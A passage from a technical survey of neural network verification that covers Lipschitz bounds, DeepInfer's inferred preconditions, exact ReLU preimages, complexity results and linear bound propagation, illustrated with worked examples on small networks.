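Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, note, so practical methods compute upper bounds. The simplest one multiplies the constants of the layers. For a weight matrix this constant is its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and for ReLU it is 1. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the resulting bound for a feedforward network:

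K ≤ ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ · ‖W⁽²⁾‖ · … · ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖

Both matrices in the example network have norm √2, so the product is 2, which happens to be exact.

The product of the layer norms can easily be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave positive inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has norm 10 and the product is 100. With five such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the product is 10¹⁰. The product bound assumes that each layer stretches its input as much as it can and that its output points in the direction the next layer stretches most. It also treats every ReLU as on.

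Xu and Sivaranjani measured an extreme case in a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. The product of the norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient at their test input had a length of 0.0015. As they shrank a ball around this input, their own upper bound on the constant within the ball fell close to 0.0015. The product was therefore about 2 × 10¹³ times too large near that input. It may be less loose for the network as a whole, because a network that is flat near one input can be steep elsewhere.

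Xu and Sivaranjani's results for a trained network are less dramatic. The network had three hidden layers, classified MNIST digits with at least 98% accuracy, and had been trained to keep its gradients small. The product was 236, and with that constant the certified radius is only 0.03 even when the top score leads the second by 10. They then computed separate constants for small balls around 20 test points, which made the certified radius 6.14 times larger on average.

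*ECLipsE* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, uses randomly generated networks with 60 neurons per layer to compare the product with a tighter upper bound. The product was 1.2 times the tighter bound with 2 layers and 2.0 times with 100 layers. These ratios are small because both are upper bounds that have to hold for all inputs. The ratios don't show how far either bound is from the true constant.

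The tighter bounds come from considering the layers together. LipSDP puts all of them into one large optimization problem, using the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, but the computation required grows steeply with depth. ECLipsE splits this problem into a series of small ones, layer by layer. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's and its memory use doesn't grow with depth. Even the exact constant would not enlarge the ball at (−0.5, 0), because it is set by the steepest place in the whole input space.

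One can also control the Lipschitz constant during training. Brau and colleagues describe networks whose layers never increase distances, so the whole network has a constant of at most 1. Such networks long did poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and *LipNeXt* (2026) calls this the main criticism of the approach. *LipNeXt* extends the approach to models with billions of parameters and reports that results improve with size. But the constraint has to be in place before training. A network fitted without one can have a large constant, as *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes.

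### Running the layers in reverse

Another idea is to undo each layer, starting from the output. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) does this with DeepInfer, a tool based on Dijkstra's calculus. DeepInfer starts from a postcondition such as "the output is at least 0.95" and works back to a threshold for each input feature.

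A weight matrix is rarely square, so it usually has no ordinary inverse. DeepInfer uses a *least-squares inverse*, γ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ, which finds the input whose output comes closest to a given target. For a linear layer Wx + b and the postcondition "output ≥ n", the rule gives the precondition

x ≥ γn − b

with the inequality applied to each entry of x. The rule for a sigmoid layer first undoes the sigmoid by replacing n with ln(n/(1 − n)). The rule for a ReLU layer adds a second condition, x ≥ γ(−b). Each layer's precondition becomes the postcondition of the layer before it, as in Dijkstra's sequence rule. The whole calculation costs about as much as backpropagation.

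The result is not a weakest precondition, or even a sufficient one. For example, take the single linear layer y = x₁ − x₂ with postcondition y ≥ 0. Here n = 0 and b = 0, so γn − b = 0 for any γ, and the rule gives x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. The input (0, 5) meets both conditions but gives y = −5. The rule also excludes the safe input (−1, −2), where y = 1. The true weakest precondition is x₁ ≥ x₂.

An inverse can find one input that produces the required output. The rule then assumes that raising any entry of that input can only raise the output, which is false when a weight is negative. In this layer x₂ has a weight of −1, so a safe region needs an upper limit on x₂, not a lower one. The formula also has two problems. WᵀW has no inverse when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, as this one does, so γ has to be some substitute. Solving Wx + b = n also gives γ(n − b), not γn − b. Neither problem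 affects the counterexample, because n and b are both zero.

DeepInfer's rule also fails on the example network, whose last layer is y = 1 − h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the ReLU outputs. The postcondition y ≥ 0 requires h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, but the rule turns it into h₁ ≥ −1 and h₂ ≥ −1, which every ReLU output satisfies. Carrying these conditions through the ReLU layer gives x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. This quarter of the square includes the unsafe input (0.8, 0.1), and 62.5% of its area is unsafe. The quarter also leaves out 86% of the weakest precondition.

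### DeepInfer as a statistical warning

DeepInfer uses its thresholds to predict whether the network's output is correct, not to decide which inputs are safe. It counts how often the validation data violate the threshold for each feature and takes the average count as a cutoff. For new data, it counts the violations again and labels the network's prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain based on how many features are above the cutoff and how many are below. An input can therefore violate several of the inferred preconditions and still have its prediction labeled correct. The labels are statistical predictions, so one has to judge them by their error rates.

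Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks that classify tabular data about diabetes, house prices, bank customers and credit risk. For the more accurate networks, they report a recall of 0.98, meaning DeepInfer passed 98% of the correct predictions. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of passed predictions that were correct, was 0.84. An earlier tool, SelfChecker, had a recall of 0.59 and an F1 score of 0.52.

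These scores are weak evidence of whether DeepInfer catches mistakes, because a monitor that passes every prediction has a recall of 1. One diabetes network was right on 119 of 153 test cases. DeepInfer passed 118 of the correct predictions and 33 of the 34 wrong ones. Its F1 score was 0.87, and passing all 153 predictions would have scored at least as well. Across the 29 networks, DeepInfer passed between 46% and 100% of the wrong predictions.

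Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between precondition violations and wrong predictions. They appear to have calculated it from the totals for each network. The test sets range from 153 to 2,116 cases, and a larger test set produces more violations and more wrong predictions even if the two are unrelated.

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024), a replication study, reproduced DeepInfer's counts of passed and flagged predictions for the diabetes and house price networks, but not for the others. It couldn't reliably reproduce the table behind the recall and F1 scores. That table also conflicts with the reproduced counts. For the same diabetes network, DeepInfer passed 108 predictions according to the counts, but the table implies 151.

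Pinconschi and colleagues then ran their own comparison on the tabular networks. DeepInfer came first with an average score of 0.41, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. However, the counts behind this score look wrong. The same diabetes network made 16 mistakes on the 77 test cases, but the DeepInfer results imply 34. The counts would match if the study swapped the correct and incorrect predictions among those that DeepInfer flagged. In that case, the predictions DeepInfer flagged on this network were wrong less often (3 of 24, or 13%) than those it passed (13 of 53, or 25%).

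The results are better for an image classifier, which DeepInfer could handle only after the researchers changed the tool to infer preconditions at an inner layer. With the same correction, 27% of the flagged predictions were wrong, compared with 10% of the others. Flags like this could help people decide which predictions to check, if someone has measured the flags' error rate on similar data.

### Learned rules and checked boxes

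*Prophecy* (2025) describes a related tool that learns preconditions from examples. It records which neurons are active when the network's output is correct and when it is wrong, then extracts rules that predict whether a new output is correct. These predictions are also statistical. The activation patterns can help split a formal proof into smaller parts, but then the guarantee comes from the proof.

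PreBoxes, which Zengyu Liu, Liqian Chen and colleagues presented at the software testing conference ISSTA (2024), adds the formal verification that DeepInfer lacks. It uses heuristics to guess a box of inputs, then verifies that every input in the box satisfies the postcondition. A bad guess can waste time but can't make the result unsound. PreBoxes can repeat the process to look for larger boxes. For y = x₁ − x₂, such a check would reject DeepInfer's region x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0. It would accept the box with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 0.5, where the lowest value of y is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. In tests on more than 20 networks and 23 properties, PreBoxes generally found less restrictive preconditions than three existing methods.

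## Computing the exact region by splitting on every ReLU

PreBoxes has to guess a region before it can check it. For a ReLU network, one can also calculate the whole weakest precondition without guessing, working backward layer by layer as Dijkstra does. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, give one rule for the matrix step and one for the ReLUs. They credit the method to earlier work by Maire and suspect that few people know of it because networks at the time used smooth activations, for which the method is only approximate.

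### The two backward rules

Suppose the condition on a layer's output is a list of linear inequalities, Cy ≤ d, with one inequality for each row of C. The outputs that satisfy it form a polytope, which may extend to infinity. If the layer computes y = Wh + b, substitution gives C(Wh + b) ≤ d, or

(CW)h ≤ d − Cb

This is again a list of linear inequalities, with no more inequalities than the original. Unlike DeepInfer's rule, this rule does not invert W, so it works for a matrix of any shape. For y = x₁ − x₂ with the postcondition y ≥ 0, it directly gives x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.

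In one of Forets and Schilling's examples, a layer computes −0.46h₁ + 0.32h₂ + 2, and the result must lie between 2 and 3. The rule turns this into 0 ≤ −0.46h₁ + 0.32h₂ ≤ 1, an infinite band in the plane.

An *activation pattern* for a ReLU layer specifies whether each neuron is on (its input zᵢ is positive) or off (zᵢ is zero or negative). For inputs with a given pattern, the layer is linear, because it leaves the values of the "on" neurons unchanged and replaces the others with 0. Each inequality in the postcondition therefore loses its terms for the "off" neurons. The precondition for the pattern consists of these shortened inequalities and the sign conditions zᵢ > 0 for each neuron that is on and zᵢ ≤ 0 for each that is off. The union of these preconditions over all patterns is the exact preimage.

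Carrying the band back through two ReLUs with inputs z₁ and z₂ gives four cases:

- If both are on, the condition is still 0 ≤ −0.46z₁ + 0.32z₂ ≤ 1.
- If only the second is on, the condition becomes 0 ≤ 0.32z₂ ≤ 1, so z₂ can be at most 3.125.
- If only the first is on, the condition becomes 0 ≤ −0.46z₁ ≤ 1. This is impossible because z₁ is positive, so the case is empty.
- If both are off, the condition is 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 1, which is always true, so the case includes every point where neither input is positive.

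Each nonempty polytope then goes back through the next matrix step, and the ReLU layer before that splits it again. At the input, one keeps only the parts inside the domain. The result is a union of non-overlapping polytopes, at most one for each activation pattern of the whole network. Zhang and colleagues use the same form for their approximations.

### The safe region of the example network

The example network computes y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the postcondition is y ≥ 0. Carrying the postcondition back through the last layer gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, where h₁ and h₂ are the ReLU outputs. The two ReLUs have four on/off patterns. The lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 are the diagonals of the square [−1, 1]², so each pattern covers a triangle of area 1.

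| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | Condition for y ≥ 0 | Safe area |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | always true | 1 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.75 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.75 |
| on | on | 2x₁ ≤ 1 | 0.25 |

The safe areas add up to 2.75 out of 4. The four pieces also fit together into one polytope. ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is always the largest of the four numbers 0, a, b and a + b, so it is at most 1 exactly when all four are. With a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, the weakest precondition is

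x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1

within the square. The safe input (0.2, 0.4) meets all three conditions, and the unsafe input (0.8, 0.1) fails the first.

The pieces form a single polytope here because y is concave, but this is rare. If the postcondition were y ≤ 0 instead, the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) would satisfy it, but their midpoint (0, 0) would not. No single polytope can describe such a set, so the answer has to remain a union of polytopes.

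### Exact preimages in practice

Forets and Schilling used their algorithm to see how a network behaves outside its training data. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three ReLUs on 100 points of the parabola x²/20, with x between −20 and 20, where the parabola never rises above 20. They then computed which inputs lead to an output between 100 and 105. The exact answer was the intervals from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. The parabola itself is in this range when |x| is between 44.72 and 45.83. Beyond the training data, the network continues in a straight line, so it reaches 100 much farther out than the parabola does. A forward method would have required guessing where to look for these inputs.

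That network has only 64 patterns. Forets and Schilling found it infeasible to go through every pattern for networks with many neurons per layer, though they noticed that most of the resulting sets were empty. They suggest following one polytope backward and returning to try another if the first turns out to be empty. This gives an inner approximation, since any part of the union is safe.

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the empty patterns by starting from the input. They restrict the network to a two-dimensional slice of its input space and store the slice as a polygon. For each ReLU in turn, they compute its input at every corner of each current polygon. If no two of a polygon's corner values have opposite signs, the ReLU is linear on that whole polygon. Otherwise, they cut the polygon along the line where the ReLU's input is zero. After the last layer, the network is linear on each of the resulting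 polygons, so they can apply the postcondition to each one and collect the safe parts, which together form the exact weakest precondition on that slice.

They tested this on a network from the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The network has five inputs and 250 ReLUs, which in principle allow about 10⁷⁵ patterns. On each of eight slices, which fixed both aircraft's speeds and relative heading and varied the intruder's position, the network had between 30,769 and 38,965 linear pieces. Computing them took 10 to 13 seconds. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried an approximation that divided each slice into 10,000 cells and used linear bounds to find a safe part of each cell. It took 127 to 153 seconds and missed part of the true region, so the exact method was both faster and more precise for two inputs.

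The method depends on the slice being two-dimensional. A polygon stored as a list of corners is easy to cut, but in higher dimensions the number of corners can grow exponentially. A box in five dimensions has 32 corners, and the box of all possible 784-pixel images has 2⁷⁸⁴. The result for a slice also doesn't cover an intruder flying at a different speed.

The exact pieces can also help repair a network. If a linear function sends every corner of a polygon into a convex safe set, it sends the whole polygon there, so conditions on finitely many corners cover infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur used this to correct the band of positions where the network advised turning toward the intruder. They held the pieces fixed and changed five weights, and the band disappeared from their plot. The network then met 99.98% of the corner conditions on that slice, up from 99.6%. On a slice with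 faster aircraft, the share rose only from 99.7% to 99.8%.

*Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) also computes exact preimages to check whether a network's decisions match what its designers intended. Computing an exact preimage takes work, but the result can then be used to answer many forward questions. *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) derives another exact method for ReLU and similar activations, but concludes that the method's exponential running time rules it out for large networks.

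### Using one activation pattern as a precondition

Checking a single pattern of which ReLUs are on and which are off is enough to find some of the inputs guaranteed to be safe. The pattern can come from any known safe input. The network is one linear function for all inputs with that pattern, so the sign conditions and the postcondition together describe a polytope of safe inputs. In the example, the input (0.2, 0.4) turns the first ReLU on and leaves the second off. Its polytope has an area of 0.75, which is 27% of the weakest precondition's area.

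Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, try to loosen such a pattern by dropping the conditions on some of its neurons. They use Reluplex, a neural network verifier, to check whether every input that meets the remaining conditions is still safe, and restore the dropped conditions if not. They work back from the last layer and stop when they can't drop any more. The number of calls to the verifier is at most the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the widest layer, whereas finding the loosest possible pattern could require checking exponentially many patterns. The remaining conditions describe a single polytope as long as, for every neuron in the pattern, the pattern also includes all the neurons that feed into it.

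In the example network, requiring both ReLUs to be off is sufficient without adding the postcondition as a constraint, because y is then 1. Both ReLUs must be included in this requirement. If only the first has to be off, the second can still output as much as 2, which would make y = −1.

Gopinath and colleagues note that a polytope found this way can be very small, because the full pattern of an input may hold only for that input and a few others very close to it. They therefore also look for patterns that involve only the neurons of one hidden layer. Many different patterns in the earlier layers can lead to the same pattern in that layer, so a single-layer pattern corresponds to a union of polytopes in the input space. They find candidate patterns by training a decision tree on recorded activations, then use the verifier to prove them.

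On an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, one candidate for the advice "clear of conflict" matched 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs. Gopinath and colleagues added conditions twice to rule out counterexamples, and Reluplex then proved the resulting version in under five minutes. They also proved 3,600 patterns, each describing a single polytope of inputs, in about a minute each on average. These results establish that the polytopes are safe, but they don't show how much of the weakest precondition the polytopes recover, because the number of recorded inputs matched doesn't measure volume.

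A pattern in a hidden layer can also split a proof in two. To show that every input in a region A leads to an output in B, one proves that every input in A produces the pattern and that the pattern guarantees B. This is Dijkstra's sequence rule with a sufficient condition in the middle instead of the weakest one. Splitting the proof this way cut the time for one ACAS Xu property from 31 minutes to 7. Reluplex alone failed to prove a second property in 12 hours, but with the patterns the proof took about three hours. Many of the checks ran in parallel, so this comparison overstates the saving in computation.

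### Simplifying the region after each layer

The exact backward method needs a lot of computation because each ReLU layer can multiply the number of polytopes. *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) keeps the number down by replacing the set with a simpler one after every layer.

To approximate the inputs that lead to a chosen set of outputs S, the method first runs the network on sample inputs that lead outside S and records the values at every layer. It then works backward from S, looking at each layer for a simple union of polytopes that contains every point leading to the set already found for the next layer, but none of the values recorded at that layer. Excluding the recorded values keeps the union from becoming too large to be useful. Logicians call a formula that separates two conditions in this way an *interpolant*.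 The result is an outer approximation of the inputs that lead to S. If S contains all the unsafe outputs, every input outside that approximation is safe, and these inputs form an inner approximation of the weakest precondition.

Their best-known test problem is a network with four inputs and two hidden layers that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The outer approximation for "left" was a union of two half-spaces, so the guaranteed region for "right" was a single polytope with two inequalities. Each approximation took less than five minutes. When Dathathri and colleagues replaced the network with a controller based on the approximation for "left", the controller still achieved a perfect score. The approximation must therefore be close to the network's behavior in the states that matter for balancing, but the score doesn't measure coverage of the whole domain.

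They also built a monitor for a simulated swimming robot with eight inputs. The monitor receives a noisy reading, in which each value may be off by up to 0.1, and must flag any reading whose true state could make the network apply a large torque. Checking a reading against the outer approximation took 0.14 seconds on average and did not require analyzing the network itself.

On small test networks, running time grew almost linearly with depth, because each step deals with only one layer. It grew exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, because checking an interpolant can require splitting on every ReLU in the layer. For a network with four layers of 16 neurons, the inner and outer approximations were close enough to determine robustness at 49 out of 50 points.

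### How hard the problem is

Course slides from École Polytechnique describe each neuron as an on-off switch, which gives a network with n ReLUs 2ⁿ possible configurations. Complexity theory explains why no known method always avoids this growth.

Deciding whether a region contains any unsafe input is *NP-complete*, which means that a "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, and that a fast method for finding the answer would also solve a large family of hard problems. The proof can be an activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, can quickly find an unsafe input with that pattern or show that there is none. The hard part is finding the right pattern. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that short proofs exist for every piecewise-linear activation, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete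 Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is already hard for networks with one layer.

The hardness proof builds a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose the inputs p, q and r are each 0 or 1, for false or true. Then 1 − ReLU(r − p − q) is 1 if "p or q or not r" holds and 0 otherwise. A puzzle with k such clauses becomes a network that adds up k of these terms, and the sum reaches k only if every clause holds. If the postcondition says that the sum must be at most k − 1, the unsafe inputs are exactly the solutions to the puzzle. (A full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

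Because each solution corresponds to one unsafe input, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) can use the same construction to prove that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete. (Counting makes sense only for a finite set of inputs, such as the numbers a computer can store.) Listing all the safe regions is #P-hard, so *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024) uses statistical estimates instead.

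These results describe how the worst-case running time grows across all possible networks. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, no algorithm can answer the question for every network in time polynomial in its size. But a particular trained network has a fixed size, and the proofs don't show that it resembles a logic puzzle. The ACAS Xu slices, for example, took seconds. No theorem shows that training produces easy networks either, so the only way to find out whether a network is easy is usually to run the method.

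The number of ReLU on/off patterns that can occur depends heavily on the number of inputs. In a layer of 50 ReLUs that receives two inputs, each ReLU switches along a line. Fifty lines divide the plane into at most 1,276 regions, so at most 1,276 of the 2⁵⁰ patterns can occur. With five inputs the limit is about 2.4 million, and with 50 or more inputs every pattern can occur. Later layers can divide each region again, but a two-dimensional slice of the input space still has far fewer regions than the 2ⁿ possible patterns of a network with n ReLUs.

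A smaller domain can also require fewer splits, because a ReLU needs splitting only if it is *unstable*, meaning that its input can be either negative or positive within the domain. Neither ReLU of the example network is unstable in the small square around (0.2, 0.4) checked earlier, so one pattern covers the whole square. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* explains that exact regions can also be computed by splitting either the inputs or the ReLUs and recording each part once it is found to be safe or unsafe. Methods in a later section combine this with bounds so that they can stop splitting early.

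Computing only an inner approximation doesn't remove the worst case. A sound method that always recovered at least half of the safe region would also determine whether a network has any safe region, which is essentially the original question with safe and unsafe outputs swapped. So on some networks, any sound method must either take a very long time or recover little of the region.

### Branches in ordinary programs

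Preconditions can grow exponentially for ordinary programs too, because Dijkstra's rule for a conditional copies the postcondition into each branch. Gopinath and colleagues compare an activation pattern to a *path constraint*, the list of branch conditions that hold along one route through a program.

Program verifiers can avoid writing out all the copies by naming each intermediate value, and the same idea works for a network. Dathathri and colleagues write h = ReLU(z) as "either h = 0 and z ≤ 0, or h = z and z ≥ 0". With one such statement per ReLU, the formula grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and a solver can search through the cases as needed. This is often enough to answer a yes-or-no question, because the solver can stop at the first unsafe input and rule out many patterns together. But describing the safe region in terms of the inputs alone requires eliminating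 the named values, which can bring back the exponential number of cases.

A network's branches can also be harder to analyze than a program's. A program often has branches that many runs skip, while every input to a network passes through every ReLU. A programmer can often explain why certain combinations of branches are impossible, but nobody chose a trained network's weights by hand, so a verifier has to work out from the weights which ReLU patterns can occur.

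## Propagating linear bounds backward to get a guaranteed region

The exact method is slow because each unstable ReLU can split the problem in two. *Bound propagation* avoids the split by replacing each unstable ReLU with two straight lines that bound it from below and above. Every step of the network then has linear bounds, so a single backward pass can propagate a safety condition to the input. The resulting region is guaranteed safe but usually smaller than the weakest precondition.

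The program y = 3 − ReLU(2x − 1), used earlier to introduce Dijkstra's rules, is small enough to work through step by step. The input x ranges over [−1, 3], and the postcondition is y ≥ 0. The weakest precondition is x ≤ 2.

### Intervals and lines

The method first runs a forward pass to compute an interval for each ReLU's input. To find the smallest possible value of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of the corresponding value and each negative weight by the upper limit. To find the largest possible value, it does the reverse. In the example, the ReLU's input z = 2x − 1 ranges from −3 to 5.

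These intervals are exact in the first layer (LeCates and Wu, 2026, *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*). In later layers they are usually too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores that the neurons of a layer all depend on the same input. To get a tighter interval for a hidden neuron, one can treat that neuron as the output and run the backward pass described below.

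Let [l, u] be the interval for a ReLU's input z. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0, so neither case needs an approximation. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable and lies between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The ReLU is convex, so it can't rise above this line in between. Any other line that stays above the ReLU on the interval also stays above this one, so no upper line is tighter.

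The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. (This α is a number, unrelated to the activation function in Jacobs and Sprunger's formula.) Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound, because αz is then at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The best α depends on the rest of the network.

For the interval [−3, 5], the upper line is 5(z + 3)/8.

### Substituting backward from the margin

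The backward pass starts from the margin. Suppose the pass has reached a layer with ReLU outputs h₁, …, hₙ and has established that, for every input in the box,

margin ≥ c₁h₁ + … + cₙhₙ + d

The next step replaces each hᵢ with a line in zᵢ without increasing the right-hand side. This requires the lower line, αᵢzᵢ, when cᵢ is positive, and the upper line when cᵢ is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. The matrix step then expresses each zᵢ exactly in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and both steps repeat until only the input x is left. The result is a linear function Ax + d that never exceeds the margin anywhere in the box.

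In the example, the ReLU has coefficient −1, so the upper line applies:

y ≥ 3 − 5(z + 3)/8 = 3 − 5(2x + 2)/8 = 1.75 − 1.25x

Swapping the two lines gives an upper bound on the margin. Here the bound is y ≤ 3 − α(2x − 1), or y ≤ 4 − 2x when α = 1.

### Why the region is guaranteed

Let m(x) be the margin, and let L(x) and U(x) be its linear lower and upper bounds on the box B. The proof takes two lines:

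- If x is in B and L(x) ≥ 0, then m(x) ≥ L(x) ≥ 0, so x is safe.
- If x is in B and safe, then U(x) ≥ m(x) ≥ 0.

The inputs in B with L(x) ≥ 0 therefore form an inner approximation of the weakest precondition, and those with U(x) ≥ 0 form an outer approximation. Zhang and colleagues prove both results for *PREMAP*. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues use them in its successor, PREMAP2, described in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025).

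In the example, the lower bound 1.75 − 1.25x is nonnegative for x ≤ 1.4, so the certified region runs from −1 to 1.4, which is 80% of the true safe interval. The upper bound 4 − 2x is nonnegative for x ≤ 2, which is exactly where the true safe interval ends. With α = 0.5, the upper bound would be 3.5 − x, which is positive on the whole domain and therefore excludes no inputs.

The guarantee holds only inside the box, because the lines are valid only on the intervals computed for it. At x = −2, for instance, the computed lower bound is 4.25, but y is 3.

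Forward verification uses the same linear function. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the function reaches its minimum over a box when each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. If the minimum is positive, the whole box is safe. Otherwise the result is "unknown" (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). In the example, the minimum is −2, at x = 3, so a forward check of the whole domain would return "unknown". Keeping the function instead of only its minimum still certifies every input up to 1.4.

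### Postconditions with several inequalities

Each linear inequality on the outputs has its own margin. One can add a final linear layer that computes these margins, which needs no approximation, and run the backward pass for each margin to get a linear inequality on the inputs. The inputs in the box that satisfy all these inequalities form a polytope. Every input in the polytope is guaranteed to satisfy each output inequality, and therefore all of them, so the polytope is an inner approximation. Dijkstra's calculus intersects the preconditions for separate conditions for the same reason.

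Zhang and colleagues' parking network takes positions in the square [0, 2]² as inputs. It picks the first lot when y₁ is the highest of its four scores, which takes three inequalities. The backward pass for two of them gives

y₁ − y₂ ≥ −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98

y₁ − y₃ ≥ 0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63

Both right-hand sides are positive at the position (0.5, 0.5), so the network is guaranteed to rank the first lot above the second and third there. Together, the two inequalities leave a region with an area of about 0.64. The first lot is the unit square [0, 1]², so the certified region covers at most about 64% of it.

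Bounding the difference y₁ − y₂ directly is better than bounding y₁ and y₂ separately and subtracting, because much of what raises one score may also raise the other, and these effects can cancel during the backward pass. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) recommend this for comparing two classes in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

If only one of several inequalities has to hold, any input that satisfies one of the linear lower bounds is safe. The certified region is then a union of polytopes instead of an intersection.

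### Comparison with backpropagation

Let c be the row of coefficients on a layer's ReLU outputs. The backward pass turns it into

(c ⊙ s)W

where s contains the slope of the line chosen for each ReLU, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and W is the layer's weight matrix. Backpropagation uses the same formula, except that s contains the derivative of each ReLU at the current input, which is 0 or 1. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, describe the network that computes their bound as "almost identical to the backpropagation network".

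A bound has to hold over the whole interval, so an unstable ReLU may get a slope such as 5/8. The pass also has to carry the constant d, which a derivative doesn't have. If no ReLU is unstable, the slopes are the derivatives, and the bound equals the linear function the network computes on the box.

For a single margin, the backward pass takes about as much computation as backpropagation. Computing the intervals can take much more. Interval arithmetic needs little more than a forward pass, but tight intervals require a backward pass from the hidden neurons too. For a network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang, Weng and colleagues give the total computation as on the order of m²n³, compared with mn³ for bounding only the n outputs of the last layer. Even so, their method took about a minute on one CPU core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic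 Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, describe a faster compromise that uses interval arithmetic for the hidden neurons and a backward pass only for the output.

The backward pass can also start from a training loss instead of a margin. The cross-entropy loss is ln S, where S is 1 divided by the probability of the correct class. Xu, Shi and colleagues compute an upper bound on S by treating it as the network's output, a technique they call *loss fusion*. This takes one backward pass instead of one per class. Training with these bounds took about three to five times as long as ordinary training, even with 200 classes.

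They use the bound to train robust classifiers, but it also gives a guaranteed region. If a linear function is at least S everywhere in the box, every input in the box where the function is less than 2 has a cross-entropy below ln 2, so its classification is guaranteed to be correct. With three or more classes, bounding each margin separately may certify more inputs.

### A sound bound that certifies almost nothing

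The two-input example network is y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with inputs in [−1, 1]² and the postcondition y ≥ 0. Both ReLU inputs range over [−2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable and their upper line is z/2 + 1. Both also have coefficient −1, so the lower bound on y uses the upper line twice:

y ≥ 1 − ((x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1) − ((x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1) = −1 − x₁

This is at least zero only when x₁ = −1. The bound is sound, but it certifies only the left edge of the square, which has zero area, even though 2.75 of the square's 4 units of area are safe.

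The linear bound is still tighter than interval arithmetic. Each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, so intervals alone give y ≥ −3, while the true minimum is −1. The linear bound never falls below −2, because it accounts for x₂ raising one ReLU's input as much as it lowers the other's.

The problem is the gap of 1 − |z|/2 between each ReLU and its upper line. The gap is zero at the ends of the interval, but the two ReLUs' inputs can't both be at an end. If x₁ + x₂ = 2, for example, then x₁ and x₂ are both 1, so x₁ − x₂ is 0, where the gap is largest. The two gaps add up to 2 − max(|x₁|, |x₂|), which is at least 1 everywhere in the square. Since y is never more than 1, the bound is never positive.

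Approximating the two ReLUs together would help. Their sum is convex and equals 1 + x₁ at the four corners of the square, so it is at most 1 + x₁ everywhere in the square. This gives y ≥ −x₁, which certifies the left half of the square, or 73% of the weakest precondition. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes that approximating several neurons at once can overcome the limits of approximating each neuron alone, but Xu, Shi and colleagues point out that this usually takes far more computation.

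The upper bounds work much better on this network. For any slopes α₁ and α₂ from 0 to 1,

y ≤ 1 − α₁(x₁ + x₂) − α₂(x₁ − x₂)

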